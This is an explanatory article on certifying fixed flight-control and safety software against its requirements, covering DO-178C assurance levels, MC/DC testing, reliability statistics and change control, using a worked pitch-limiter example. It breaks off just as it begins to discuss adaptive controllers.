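# Certifying fixed control software against its original requirements, and why the method fails for adaptive systems

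## How is a fixed control program certified against its requirements?

A regulator or an independent assessor must find control software acceptably safe before it enters service, whether it moves an airliner's elevators, sets an infusion pump's dose or closes a chemical plant's shutdown valves. The established method assumes that the program is fixed. Engineers write down what the program must do, show that it does so, and record exactly which program they examined. Their evidence still applies to a copy loaded ten years later because the program has not changed. An adaptive controller does not fit this method because it changes its own parameters during operation in response to how the controlled system behaves. After an hour in service, it may respond to an input differently from the controller the engineers tested. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation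 Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) identify the method's underlying assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins.

### What the program does and what the certificate covers

A control program repeats a short cycle, typically dozens of times a second. The computer reads its sensors, which on an aircraft measure airspeed, pitch angle and the angle at which the air meets the wing. It compares the measured state with the commanded one, computes a correction and sends it to an actuator, such as the hydraulic jack that moves the elevator. The sensors register the aircraft's response, and the next cycle starts from there. The control law is the rule that turns measurements into commands, and the gains are the fixed multipliers in that rule. A gain of 2 might mean two degrees of elevator for every degree of error.

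One set of gains rarely suits a whole flight, because a heavy, slow aircraft responds to its elevator differently from a light, fast one. The program therefore looks up the gains for the current flight condition in a table. The computer scientist Rushby writes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that there are often as many as 30 of these gain schedules. Such a controller changes its behaviour in flight but is still a fixed program, because engineers worked out every entry in the table beforehand.

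*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between regulations, certification and standards. Regulations are the rules that an authority sets for safe design and operation. Certification is an independent body's determination that a system complies with those rules. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that guide people in proving compliance. In American civil aviation, the FAA makes the determination, and documents such as DO-178C are standards.

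The FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so the evidence about the software is one part of a larger demonstration of compliance. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the FAA takes this approach because experience has shown that many hazards arise from interactions between supposedly separate systems. He cites an incident in which false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the slats on the wings' leading edges to retract during take-off. The manufacturer applies for approval of an aircraft type, agrees with the FAA on which regulations and special conditions apply, and proposes how it will show compliance.

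### From hazard to assurance level

A pitch-command limiter can illustrate the whole certification process. On an aircraft with electronic flight controls, the pilot's stick commands a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls. If the angle between the wing and the airflow (the angle of attack) grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The limiter caps the nose-up command when the aircraft is close to a stall. The thresholds below are invented, and a real limiter is much more complex.

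Before anybody writes code, safety analysts assess the consequences of loss of function, malfunction, and unintended function. Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than loss. For example, if the limiter stops working, the pilot loses a protection but can still fly the aircraft with care. If it activates when it should not, the pilot may be unable to raise the nose fast enough to clear an obstacle. The analysts grade each failure condition by severity, from no effect to catastrophic, which means it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. ARP4761, a recommended practice of the engineering society SAE, describes the methods for this assessment. Its companion, ARP4754, describes the development process around it, in which designers respond to the hazards with backups, fault tolerance or a different layout.

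The more severe a failure condition is, the less probable it must be. A catastrophic failure condition must not result from a single failure and must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's advisory material explains as not expected in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. Engineers put this at one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Rushby reconstructs the figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to occur in 10⁷ hours, each must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are far bigger and fly more than this calculation assumes, but engineers still use the figure.

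The software's assurance level determines how rigorously it must be developed, and depends on the severity of the worst failure it could contribute to. The table combines Rushby's figures with the coverage rules in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by engineers from NASA, industry and the FAA. The numbers of objectives come from DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the software standard. Its successor, DO-178C, changed them slightly.

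| Level | Worst failure condition | Associated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 | None |
| E | No effect | None | None | None |

Suppose the analysts decide that a limiter that wrongly holds the nose down near the ground could cause a crash. The limiter is then Level A. Designers can sometimes change the architecture so that a program needs only a lower level, for example by pairing a Level C program with a simple Level A monitor, but this limiter has no such safeguard.

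### Requirements, code and the trace between them

Under ARP4754, systems engineers write requirements for the aircraft function and assign some of them to software. Software engineers refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. The chain for the limiter might look like this.

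| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement S-4 | When the aircraft is close to a stall in flight, the flight control system shall limit how fast the pilot can raise the nose. |
| High-level requirement H-12 | While the aircraft is airborne, if the angle of attack exceeds 12 degrees or the airspeed is below 130 knots, the software shall hold the nose-up pitch-rate command to at most 2 degrees per second. |
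| Low-level requirement L-12.1 | In every cycle, if *airborne* is true and either *alpha* > 12.0 or *airspeed* < 130.0, replace *pitch_cmd* by the smaller of *pitch_cmd* and 2.0. |
| Code | `if airborne and (alpha > 12.0 or airspeed < 130.0) then pitch_cmd := min(pitch_cmd, 2.0);` |

The engineers record these links in both directions, which is called traceability. A reviewer can start from H-12 and check that somebody has implemented it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. If a line has no requirement above it, someone must explain why it is there.

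Some requirements don't come from a higher-level requirement. The programmer may find that the angle-of-attack signal is noisy and decide to average the last few readings. Nothing in S-4 calls for averaging, so the engineers record it as a derived requirement and send it back to the safety analysts, who have to consider that averaging also delays the limiter. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that if the engineers don't record the requirement, nobody will test it, and checking the tests against the requirements will not reveal the gap.

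Engineers review each step by checking the high-level requirements against the system requirements, the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, and the code against the low-level requirements. At the higher assurance levels, people outside the development team must do some of this work. The FAA delegates much of its oversight to Designated Engineering Representatives, specialists whom it approves but the companies employ. Rushby concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that an insider may know the system better than any visitor could.

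All of this is verification, which shows that the program meets its requirements. Systems and safety engineers handle validation at a higher level, where they check whether H-12 is the right requirement and whether 12 degrees is the right number. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the software process treats its requirements as "assumed to be correct and complete".

### Tests from the requirements

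The testers take the expected results from requirement H-12 and don't consult the code. If they took them from the code, the tests would only confirm that the program behaves as written. In every test, the simulated pilot asks for 6 degrees per second nose-up. The program outputs 2 degrees per second if the limiter is active and 6 if it is inactive.

Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing a threshold slightly below, exactly at, and slightly above its value. For a signal that resolves a tenth of a degree, the testers set the airspeed to 200 knots, well above the airspeed threshold, and try angles of attack of 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 degrees, expecting outputs of 6, 6 and 2. Angles of 5 and 25 degrees would also produce one inactive and one active result, but a program with 21.0 mistyped for 12.0 would pass those tests. The testers check the airspeed threshold in the same way at 129, 130 and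 131 knots, with the angle of attack held low. They then test robustness by giving the limiter abnormal inputs, such as readings outside the sensor's range.

These tests cannot show that the program does nothing else. For example, a programmer might leave in a development branch that switches the limiter off whenever a maintenance flag is set. H-12 does not mention the flag, so no tester writes a test for it, and every test passes. Engineers measure structural coverage largely to catch such code. A tool records which parts of the program run during the requirements-based tests, and its log shows that the maintenance branch never ran. The engineers must then remove the code, or find the missing requirement and test against that. They may not fill the gap with a test written from the code, because such a test would not show whether the branch should exist.

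The coverage measures differ in how thorough the tests must be. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, which a single test with the limiter active achieves. Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false. Two tests achieve this for the limiter, one with the aircraft airborne and fast at a high angle of attack, and one with the same conditions but a low angle. A program that omitted both the airborne check and the airspeed check would still pass these two tests.

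Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the Level A criterion, closes this gap. It also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions are held fixed. The limiter's decision is A and (B or C), where A is "airborne", B is "angle of attack above 12 degrees" and C is "airspeed below 130 knots". Four tests are enough, each named by the truth values of A, B and C in that order.

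| Test | A: airborne | B: high angle of attack | C: low airspeed | Decision | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true | 2 |
| FTF | false | true | false | false | 6 |
| TFF | true | false | false | false | 6 |
| TFT | true | false | true | true | 2 |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different outcomes, which shows that being airborne matters. In the same way, TTF and TFF differ only in B, which shows that the angle of attack matters, and TFF and TFT differ only in C, which shows that the airspeed matters. If the programmer had forgotten the airborne check, FTF would give 2 instead of the required 6. Typing "and" instead of "or" inside the brackets would make TTF fail.

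A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2ⁿ for every combination. For the limiter, that means four tests instead of eight. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logic expressions in five Level A avionics units from 1995. Over four fifths of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while 37 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

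Even full MC/DC coverage can miss an error, as the limiter shows. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets, so that the code computes (A and B) or C. All four tests still give the expected outputs, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The error appears only when A is false and C is true, which means the aircraft is on the ground and slow. This happens on every take-off run, and the faulty limiter would hold back the nose-up command until the aircraft passed 130 knots. A tester who checks the condition "while the aircraft is airborne" will try low airspeed on the ground and catch the error, but full coverage does not require that test.

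The layout of the code also affects which tests satisfy MC/DC. A programmer could compute "B or C" in one statement, store the result, and combine it with A in the next. The logic is the same, but three tests (TTF, FFT and TFF) now satisfy MC/DC for each statement, and none shows that low airspeed triggers the limiter in flight. Hayhurst and colleagues, who give the same example with other letters, also warn that coverage of the source code may not extend to the compiled machine instructions. Level A therefore requires extra checks on any instructions that engineers cannot trace to the source.

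Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. An applicant may propose a substitute that meets the "intent" of the objective, but DO-178B does not define that intent. Rushby finds three plausible intents for MC/DC: to make testing thorough, to expose code that no requirement accounts for, and to force engineers to write requirements almost as detailed as the code's branching, because tests drawn from vaguer requirements would not achieve the required coverage. A substitute that only made testing thorough might not serve the other two purposes.

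### Timing, configuration and approval

A control program must produce its outputs on time as well as correctly. If the control cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, every computation in it has to finish within that time for any inputs. Engineers establish the program's worst-case execution time by analyzing its paths, measuring its execution time, or both. In the limiter, if the computer stops evaluating the decision as soon as the result is settled, the longest path is TFT, which checks all three conditions and then computes the minimum. Real programs have many more paths, and modern processors make the time of each one harder to predict, but the paths and the limits on the loops do not change while engineers look for the worst case.

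The engineers also record the configuration, which is the version of each requirement, source file, compiler and test that belongs to the program under approval, so that the evidence is tied to that particular program. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the advisory circular that recognises DO-178C, applies this to software installed on the aircraft. Where mechanics can load software in the field, it must be possible to verify the part number of the loaded software, and there must be protection against corrupted or partial loading and against anyone enabling the loading function in flight. For Levels A to C, the source code and the design description form part of the approved type design.

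Under the same circular, the applicant should meet every DO-178C objective for the assigned level, submit a core set of documents, beginning with a plan for the software aspects of certification, and make the other documents available on request. DO-178C also describes activities that can satisfy the objectives and the evidence that they have been satisfied. Formally, this approach is only one acceptable means of compliance. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European counterpart, also allows alternatives if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them.

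### Separate evidence for the control law

An aircraft with a bad control law will fly badly even if the code implements the law perfectly, so control engineers gather their own evidence about the law. They design it against a mathematical model of the aircraft and show that it brings errors smoothly to zero in the model. No aircraft matches its model exactly. The differences Rushby lists include actuator performance, weight distribution, and the rivets, dents, paint and dirt on the surfaces. The engineers must show that the law tolerates such differences, and they do this with two classical measures, the gain margin and the phase margin.

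Both come from following a signal once around the loop, from controller to aircraft to sensor and back. At each frequency ω the loop multiplies the signal's size by |L(jω)| and delays it by some fraction of a cycle, which engineers express as an angle. Feedback works by subtracting the returning signal. If the signal comes back half a cycle late, 180 degrees, the subtraction turns into an addition, and if it also comes back at full strength, the oscillation sustains itself. The margins measure the distance from that condition:

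- Gain margin = 1 / |L(jω₁₈₀)|, where ω₁₈₀ is the frequency at which the lag is 180 degrees.
- Phase margin = 180° − the lag at ω꜀, where ω꜀ is the frequency at which the signal returns at full strength, |L(jω꜀)| = 1.

If the signal returns at 0.4 of its strength at ω₁₈₀, the gain margin is 2.5, so the elevator could be two and a half times as powerful as the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable. Dividing the phase margin by ω꜀ gives the delay the loop can tolerate. A margin of 45 degrees (π/4 radians) at ω꜀ = 3 radians per second allows (π/4)/3, or about 0.26 seconds, of unforeseen delay. Engineers compute these margins on a linear approximation of the aircraft, for one set of gains at a time. A controller with 30 gain schedules needs 30 analyses, plus a demonstration that moving between schedules is safe. Engineers then run simulations that include the effects the linear model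 leaves out.

These margins do not appear in the regulations. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the American rules for large aeroplanes set requirements that a flight test can demonstrate. After a disturbance, the aircraft must return close to its trimmed speed, and its short-period oscillations must be heavily damped, usually dying away within about one cycle. Test pilots therefore disturb the real aircraft, and engineers measure how it settles. Flight testing exercises the control law, its code and the actual airframe together, so it can expose an error in the model that checking against the model would miss.

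### Correct software and safe software

Rushby, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, a set of slides under the same title as his paper, marks the point where one kind of reasoning gives way to another. Safety analysis works down from the aircraft through its systems and subsystems until it reaches components that engineers simply have to build right. Software is such a component, and hence "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety". The safety of the limiter was settled, well or badly, when somebody wrote S-4 and H-12. (Derived requirements are the exception, since they go back to the safety analysts.)

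If the vane that measures the angle of attack jams at 20 degrees, the limiter holds back the nose-up command on an otherwise healthy aircraft, at every speed, for the rest of the flight. The code is correct, and the trace and coverage are complete. The fault is in H-12, which relies on a single unchecked reading, and only validation could have caught it.

Rushby concludes from incident reports, supported by anecdote, that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The evidence is limited because companies do not publish their internal data, and outsiders learn of a flaw only when it causes an incident. But the known cases fit his conclusion. In 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched violently off Western Australia, seriously injuring people on board, after logic meant to reject bad angle-of-attack readings let some through. When Rushby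 wrote, around 2012, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. That is harder to say after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty angle-of-attack sensor, as its design allowed.

The assurance levels also raise the question of how more evidence of correctness supports a lower failure rate. The hazard analysis is expressed in failure rates, but the software objectives concern correctness, and a Level A program only has to meet more of these objectives than a program at a lower level. Nobody can test the required failure rate directly. Rushby estimates that random testing can support a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand, whereas 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 114,000 years of testing.

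His answer builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Call a program perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection in this sense is stricter than correctness, since it measures the program against what the requirements should have been. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but one can attach a probability to it, and more verification should raise that probability. A perfect program never fails, so

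P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators in effect assume that a program is imperfect and test heavily to lower the probability that it will fail. Aviation regulators assume that an imperfect program will fail, so they rely entirely on making imperfection unlikely. On that assumption, if Level A software really fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, the standard must be producing programs with less than one chance in a billion of being imperfect. Rushby doubts this. The incidents suggest to him a failure rate nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the enormous amount of system and flight testing, for which applicants claim no credit under DO-178B, may account for a factor of 10⁻³. The standard itself would then reduce the probability of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and he says he does not know which account is true. He also attributes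 the good record partly to things outside the standard, such as experienced companies, careful accident investigation and aircraft that change slowly from one generation to the next. The process works well for the kinds of aircraft it was developed alongside, but nobody can say precisely which parts of it are responsible.

### The same pattern in industry

Outside aviation, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Fisher and colleagues note that the car industry's ISO 26262 is derived from it. Analysts identify a plant's hazards and define safety functions against them, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit. Each function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how much risk it has to remove. At level 4, a function in continuous use should fail dangerously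 less than once in 10⁸ hours. Engineers write safety requirements for the software, design and code to them, and verify the result with techniques that the standard recommends more strongly as the level rises. An assessor with some independence from the project then judges the whole. Unlike in aviation, a supplier can obtain a certificate for a single component, such as a programmable safety controller, and the plant's engineers must then show that they use it within the stated conditions. The evidence still applies only to one recorded version of the program, and anyone who modifies that version must first analyze what the change affects.

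## Why does one certification last, and what happens when the program is changed?

When a regulator certifies an aircraft, its finding covers flights decades later, although all the evidence comes from before the aircraft enters service. Anyone who relies on the certificate infers that the program will behave acceptably in service because it met its requirements when engineers examined it. This inference depends on four assumptions: the program in service is the one the engineers examined; it behaves repeatably, giving the same output whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs; its requirements cover every situation that matters; and it runs in the environment the engineers assumed.

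### What secures the four assumptions

The program's identity is the easiest to secure, because two copies of a file either match or they don't. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to the agency's certification staff, describes two inspections. Before an official test of the equipment, an inspector checks that the engineers took the right files from their controlled library, followed the approved instructions for building and loading the program, and ended up with the right part number and version in the unit. The inspector also verifies any integrity checks, typically a number computed from all the bits in the file, which will almost certainly differ if the copy is damaged. Before an official ground or flight test of the whole aircraft, a second inspection confirms that the aircraft has the correct version of the program and that the program starts up.

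A fixed program behaves repeatably largely because it does not change. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) point out that software does not wear out as hardware does. Its faults are present from the beginning, and its failures look random only because inputs from the outside world arrive in an unpredictable order. Engineers protect this repeatability by starting the program in a known state, bounding its execution time and keeping other programs out of its memory. The program's output may still depend on earlier inputs, for example if the pitch limiter averages the last few angle-of-attack readings. But the engineers know how many readings it keeps, and each one drops out of the average within a fraction of a second.

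The assumption that the requirements are complete depends on validation, the safety analysts' review of derived requirements, and flight testing. Structural coverage cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. The incidents that Rushby traced to wrong requirements suggest that completeness is the weakest of the four assumptions.

The assumption about the environment is easy to overlook because it concerns nothing inside the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it works in. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. In aviation, the regulator also approves operating limitations, which help keep the environment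 fixed. If a manufacturer moved the limiter unchanged to an aircraft whose wing stalls at 11 degrees, the code would still pass all the old tests for requirement H-12, but its 12-degree threshold would be too high to prevent a stall.

### Why nobody measures the failure rate instead

In principle, a regulator could ignore the development process and run the program long enough to measure how often it fails. Butler and Finelli's model of software failure can be used to calculate how long the test must be. Suppose the program has the same small probability *p* of failing on each input, and receives *K* inputs an hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to e^(−λ*t*), where λ = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

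Now suppose the program runs for *T* hours without failing. If its true failure rate were λ or worse, the chance of such a clean run would be at most e^(−λ*T*). A tester who wants to claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below λ needs that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for *T* gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

For a rate of one in a billion per hour at 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the program must run for about 4.6 billion hours, or some 525,000 years, without a failure. The table applies the same formula to the rates associated with each assurance level.

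| Level | Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours at 99% confidence | Time with one copy on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

A hundred test rigs could cover the Level C figure in about six months, but 10,000 rigs would need more than 50 years for Level A. Accepting less confidence doesn't shorten the testing much, since even Rushby's figure of 114,000 years (10⁹ hours) gives only 63% confidence. The target is still defensible, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

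Butler and Finelli examine several ways of shortening the test, including running it faster than real time. Suppose a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission and receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, one failure can be expected in about 1.3 years of testing. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip. At ten inputs a second, the same calculation gives 1.14 million years.

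Another approach is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and to project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 over six bug fixes. If the fitted trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the accumulated test time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini also cited data from some large systems in which about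 a third of the faults each produced an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution.

Redundancy does not shorten the testing needed to show that a program is reliable. Suppose three teams write the program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are hard for everybody. Engineers therefore cannot multiply the separate failure rates. They have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same level.

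All of these figures assume that *p* stays constant. Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that if *p* varied with time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of the mission, with the system in a state it might have reached by then. They consider that even less feasible. The footnote applies directly to any controller whose responses change as it runs.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

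The formula treats the tester as someone who knows nothing about how the program was built. Littlewood and Strigini drop that restriction by using Bayesian inference, in which an assessor begins with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and revises it in the light of the test. For an assessor who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance, the probability that a program will survive another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

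*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An assessor can give a program an even chance of lasting a billion hours only after watching it run for a billion without failure.

A strong prior can make up the difference, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and is willing to test for a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. A good development method's track record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, there is still about a 4.5% chance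 that the next program misses its target. Combining that record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

Rushby offers a more hopeful calculation, based on the probability that a program is perfect. Nuclear regulators typically want tests to show that a protection program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that moderate assurance work leaves at most a one-in-ten chance that the program is imperfect, tests would only have to show less than one failure in 100 demands. At 99% confidence, that cuts the number of failure-free tests needed from about 4,600 to about 460. The same reasoning helps much less at Level A. A year of running on one rig without a failure supports a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so, very roughly, the engineers would still have to justify a claim that the chance of imperfection is about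 two in a million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message of the paper they had submitted two decades earlier still held. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what assessors can demonstrate, since that depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more operation, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test equipment judges every output correctly. They also complained that the industry had collected little evidence about how well its recommended practices work.

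Later research has tried to establish how much assessors can safely rely on prior evidence. In conservative Bayesian methods, they commit only to a few beliefs they can defend, then take the worst result consistent with those beliefs. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that a program will go on running without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if successive tests may be correlated, a long run of successes can lower a conservative assessor's confidence, so testing may not compensate for weak prior evidence. One explanation is that the successes may be evidence only that the tests resemble one another.

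*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data such as defect rates, on the grounds that the available methods did not merit confidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand it, and a company that only follows them may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

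Aviation relies on process and analysis partly because engineers can finish reviews, requirements-based tests and coverage measurements before an aircraft enters service, but cannot finish the 525,000-year test needed to measure the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the impossibility of measuring this rate does not make these methods sufficient, though some people cite it to defend the DO-178B approach. The methods do give reason to believe that one particular program contains no dangerous fault, but any edit to the program can undermine that belief.

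### What happens when engineers change the program

Most bug fixes improve a program, but Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper bound on the unreliability a bad one may introduce. An assessor who relied on testing alone would have to run the new version for a long time to be confident that it was as good as the old one. Engineers avoid starting again by working out what the change can affect, which is called change impact analysis. According to the American aerospace industry's trade association (AIA, 2022), they usually identify the direct changes first, and then the areas that they don't intend to change but that the change may affect. They then classify the change by its relative risk and decide what they must verify again.

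Suppose pilots report that the limiter is too cautious when the slats are out, because extended slats let the wing reach a higher angle before it stalls. The engineers decide to raise the threshold from 12 to 14 degrees whenever the slats are extended. The direct changes are to requirement H-12, the low-level requirement beneath it and one line of code. By following the trace links and the flow of data, the engineers find several other areas that the change affects:

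- The limiter now depends on the slat-position signal. A false "extended" reading would raise the threshold just when the wing needs the lower one, so the safety analysts have to reopen their assessment.
- The decision in the code has more conditions than before, and the four original tests no longer achieve MC/DC.
- The longest path through the code may take more time, which means repeating the timing analysis.
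- The old flight tests with the slats extended exercised a limiter that came in at 12 degrees, so test pilots may need to repeat them.

The engineers must also justify what they do not recheck. They can keep the evidence for a fuel-gauge program, for example, if that program uses none of the limiter's outputs and the two programs cannot interfere with each other's memory or timing.

European rules, set out in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* and the points that follow it, classify every change to a certified type as minor or major, and the class determines the route to approval. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. A change is normally major if it alters the operating limitations, affects a function whose failure could be catastrophic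 or hazardous, requires a considerable amount of new evidence, or needs a method of showing compliance that EASA has not previously accepted for that kind of change. Applicants should consult EASA when in doubt and record the reasons for their decision.

The UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*, the British version of the same guidance, is more specific about software. Where the failure effect is major or worse, it classifies two kinds of change as major: changing the executable code of a Level A or Level B program, with one exception for parameter values, and moving a program up to, or down from, Level A, B or C. The slat change alters Level A code and adds a new input, so it is a major change even though it affects only one line.

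After the analysis, the engineers update the requirements, repeat the affected reviews and tests, measure coverage again and rerun enough of the old tests to catch unexpected side effects. They give the result a new version and part number and record it in a new configuration index. Some regulators accept plans for future changes in advance, but ordinarily the engineers finish the new version before presenting the evidence for it. Mechanics can then load it, and the inference from past evidence to future service starts again for the new version. The work is slow and expensive. *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software* (Rayrole, Faura and Gatti, 2013), a paper from the avionics manufacturer Thales, reports that developers have to repeat most of the development procedures each time somebody modifies the software.

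### Variation that the process already allows

Manufacturers therefore try to build in the differences they expect to need. The exception in the British guidance covers a change that only varies a parameter within a range engineers have already verified. If they had verified the original limiter for every threshold from 10 to 14 degrees, the altered code alone would not make moving it from 12 to 13 a major change. Testing the two ends of the range is not enough. A mechanical part that survives a heavy load will usually survive a lighter one, but a program can work at 10 and 14 degrees and fail at 13. The engineers have to analyze how the code uses the number, which is easy for a threshold that appears in a single comparison and much harder for a gain that affects every later calculation in a feedback loop. They also have to check that the aircraft flies safely with each permitted value.

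Suppliers can also put such values in a separate data file, along with switches that select optional functions. The company that assembles the aircraft's systems can then adapt the program to a particular model without changing its code. One file might set the limiter's threshold for a short-bodied aircraft, and another might set it for a stretched version and switch on the slat logic. The certification evidence remains valid because the engineers checked each permitted setting before anyone could select it. Rayrole and colleagues observe that this restricts the files to adjustments the developers planned in detail. The number of variants also grows quickly. Ten independent on/off options produce 1,024 combinations, so the engineers must either forbid most of them or show that the options don't interact.

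Unplanned changes require new code, but engineers can limit how much of the old evidence those changes invalidate. On many modern aircraft, several programs share one computer, and the operating system gives each program its own memory and slots of processor time. These partitions prevent a faulty program from overwriting another's data or using up its time. Engineers can therefore modify one partition and verify it again while keeping the approval of the others, an approach called incremental certification. The partitions do not stop a program from sending a wrong value to another program through a permitted channel. So, according to Rushby's summary of DO-297, the guidance for shared computers, applicants must show that each function works both alone and alongside the other software on a fully loaded machine. The FAA also lets applicants carry evidence for some reusable components, such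 as operating systems, from one project to the next.

Replacing a whole partition to change a few lines is cumbersome, so Rayrole and colleagues propose a smaller unit. Their example is a program that manages a rack of computers and must shut some of them down when part of the power supply fails. The program's supplier leaves out the rule for choosing which computers to shut down, and the company assembling the aircraft writes it in a restricted language. Code in this language cannot access memory outside its declared variables, and a certified compiler calculates the longest time the rule can take to run. At start-up, a second certified program checks that the rule fits the memory and time set aside for it, so any mismatch is found before the rule is needed. The "adaptability" in the paper's title refers to changes engineers can make on the ground. They must still certify the new rule before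 it is loaded, and it does not change in flight.

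## What changes inside an adaptive controller while it runs?

In flight, an adaptive controller changes the numbers by which it multiplies its measurements, without anyone reconfiguring it. Its program code and adaptation law stay the same.

### Four kinds of controller

Wilkinson and colleagues call a system adaptive if it uses active feedback to change its behaviour to pursue a goal while the system or its surroundings change. They divide feedback into four steps: collecting data, analyzing it, deciding and acting. In a conventional controller, the deciding step selects a response that engineers worked out beforehand. In an adaptive controller, it produces a new parameter value, and the next measurements show whether that value works better. The table applies this test to four designs for controlling an aircraft's pitch.

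| Design | What engineers fix before service | What varies in service | Adaptive by this test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains | One set of gains | Only the measurements and commands | No |
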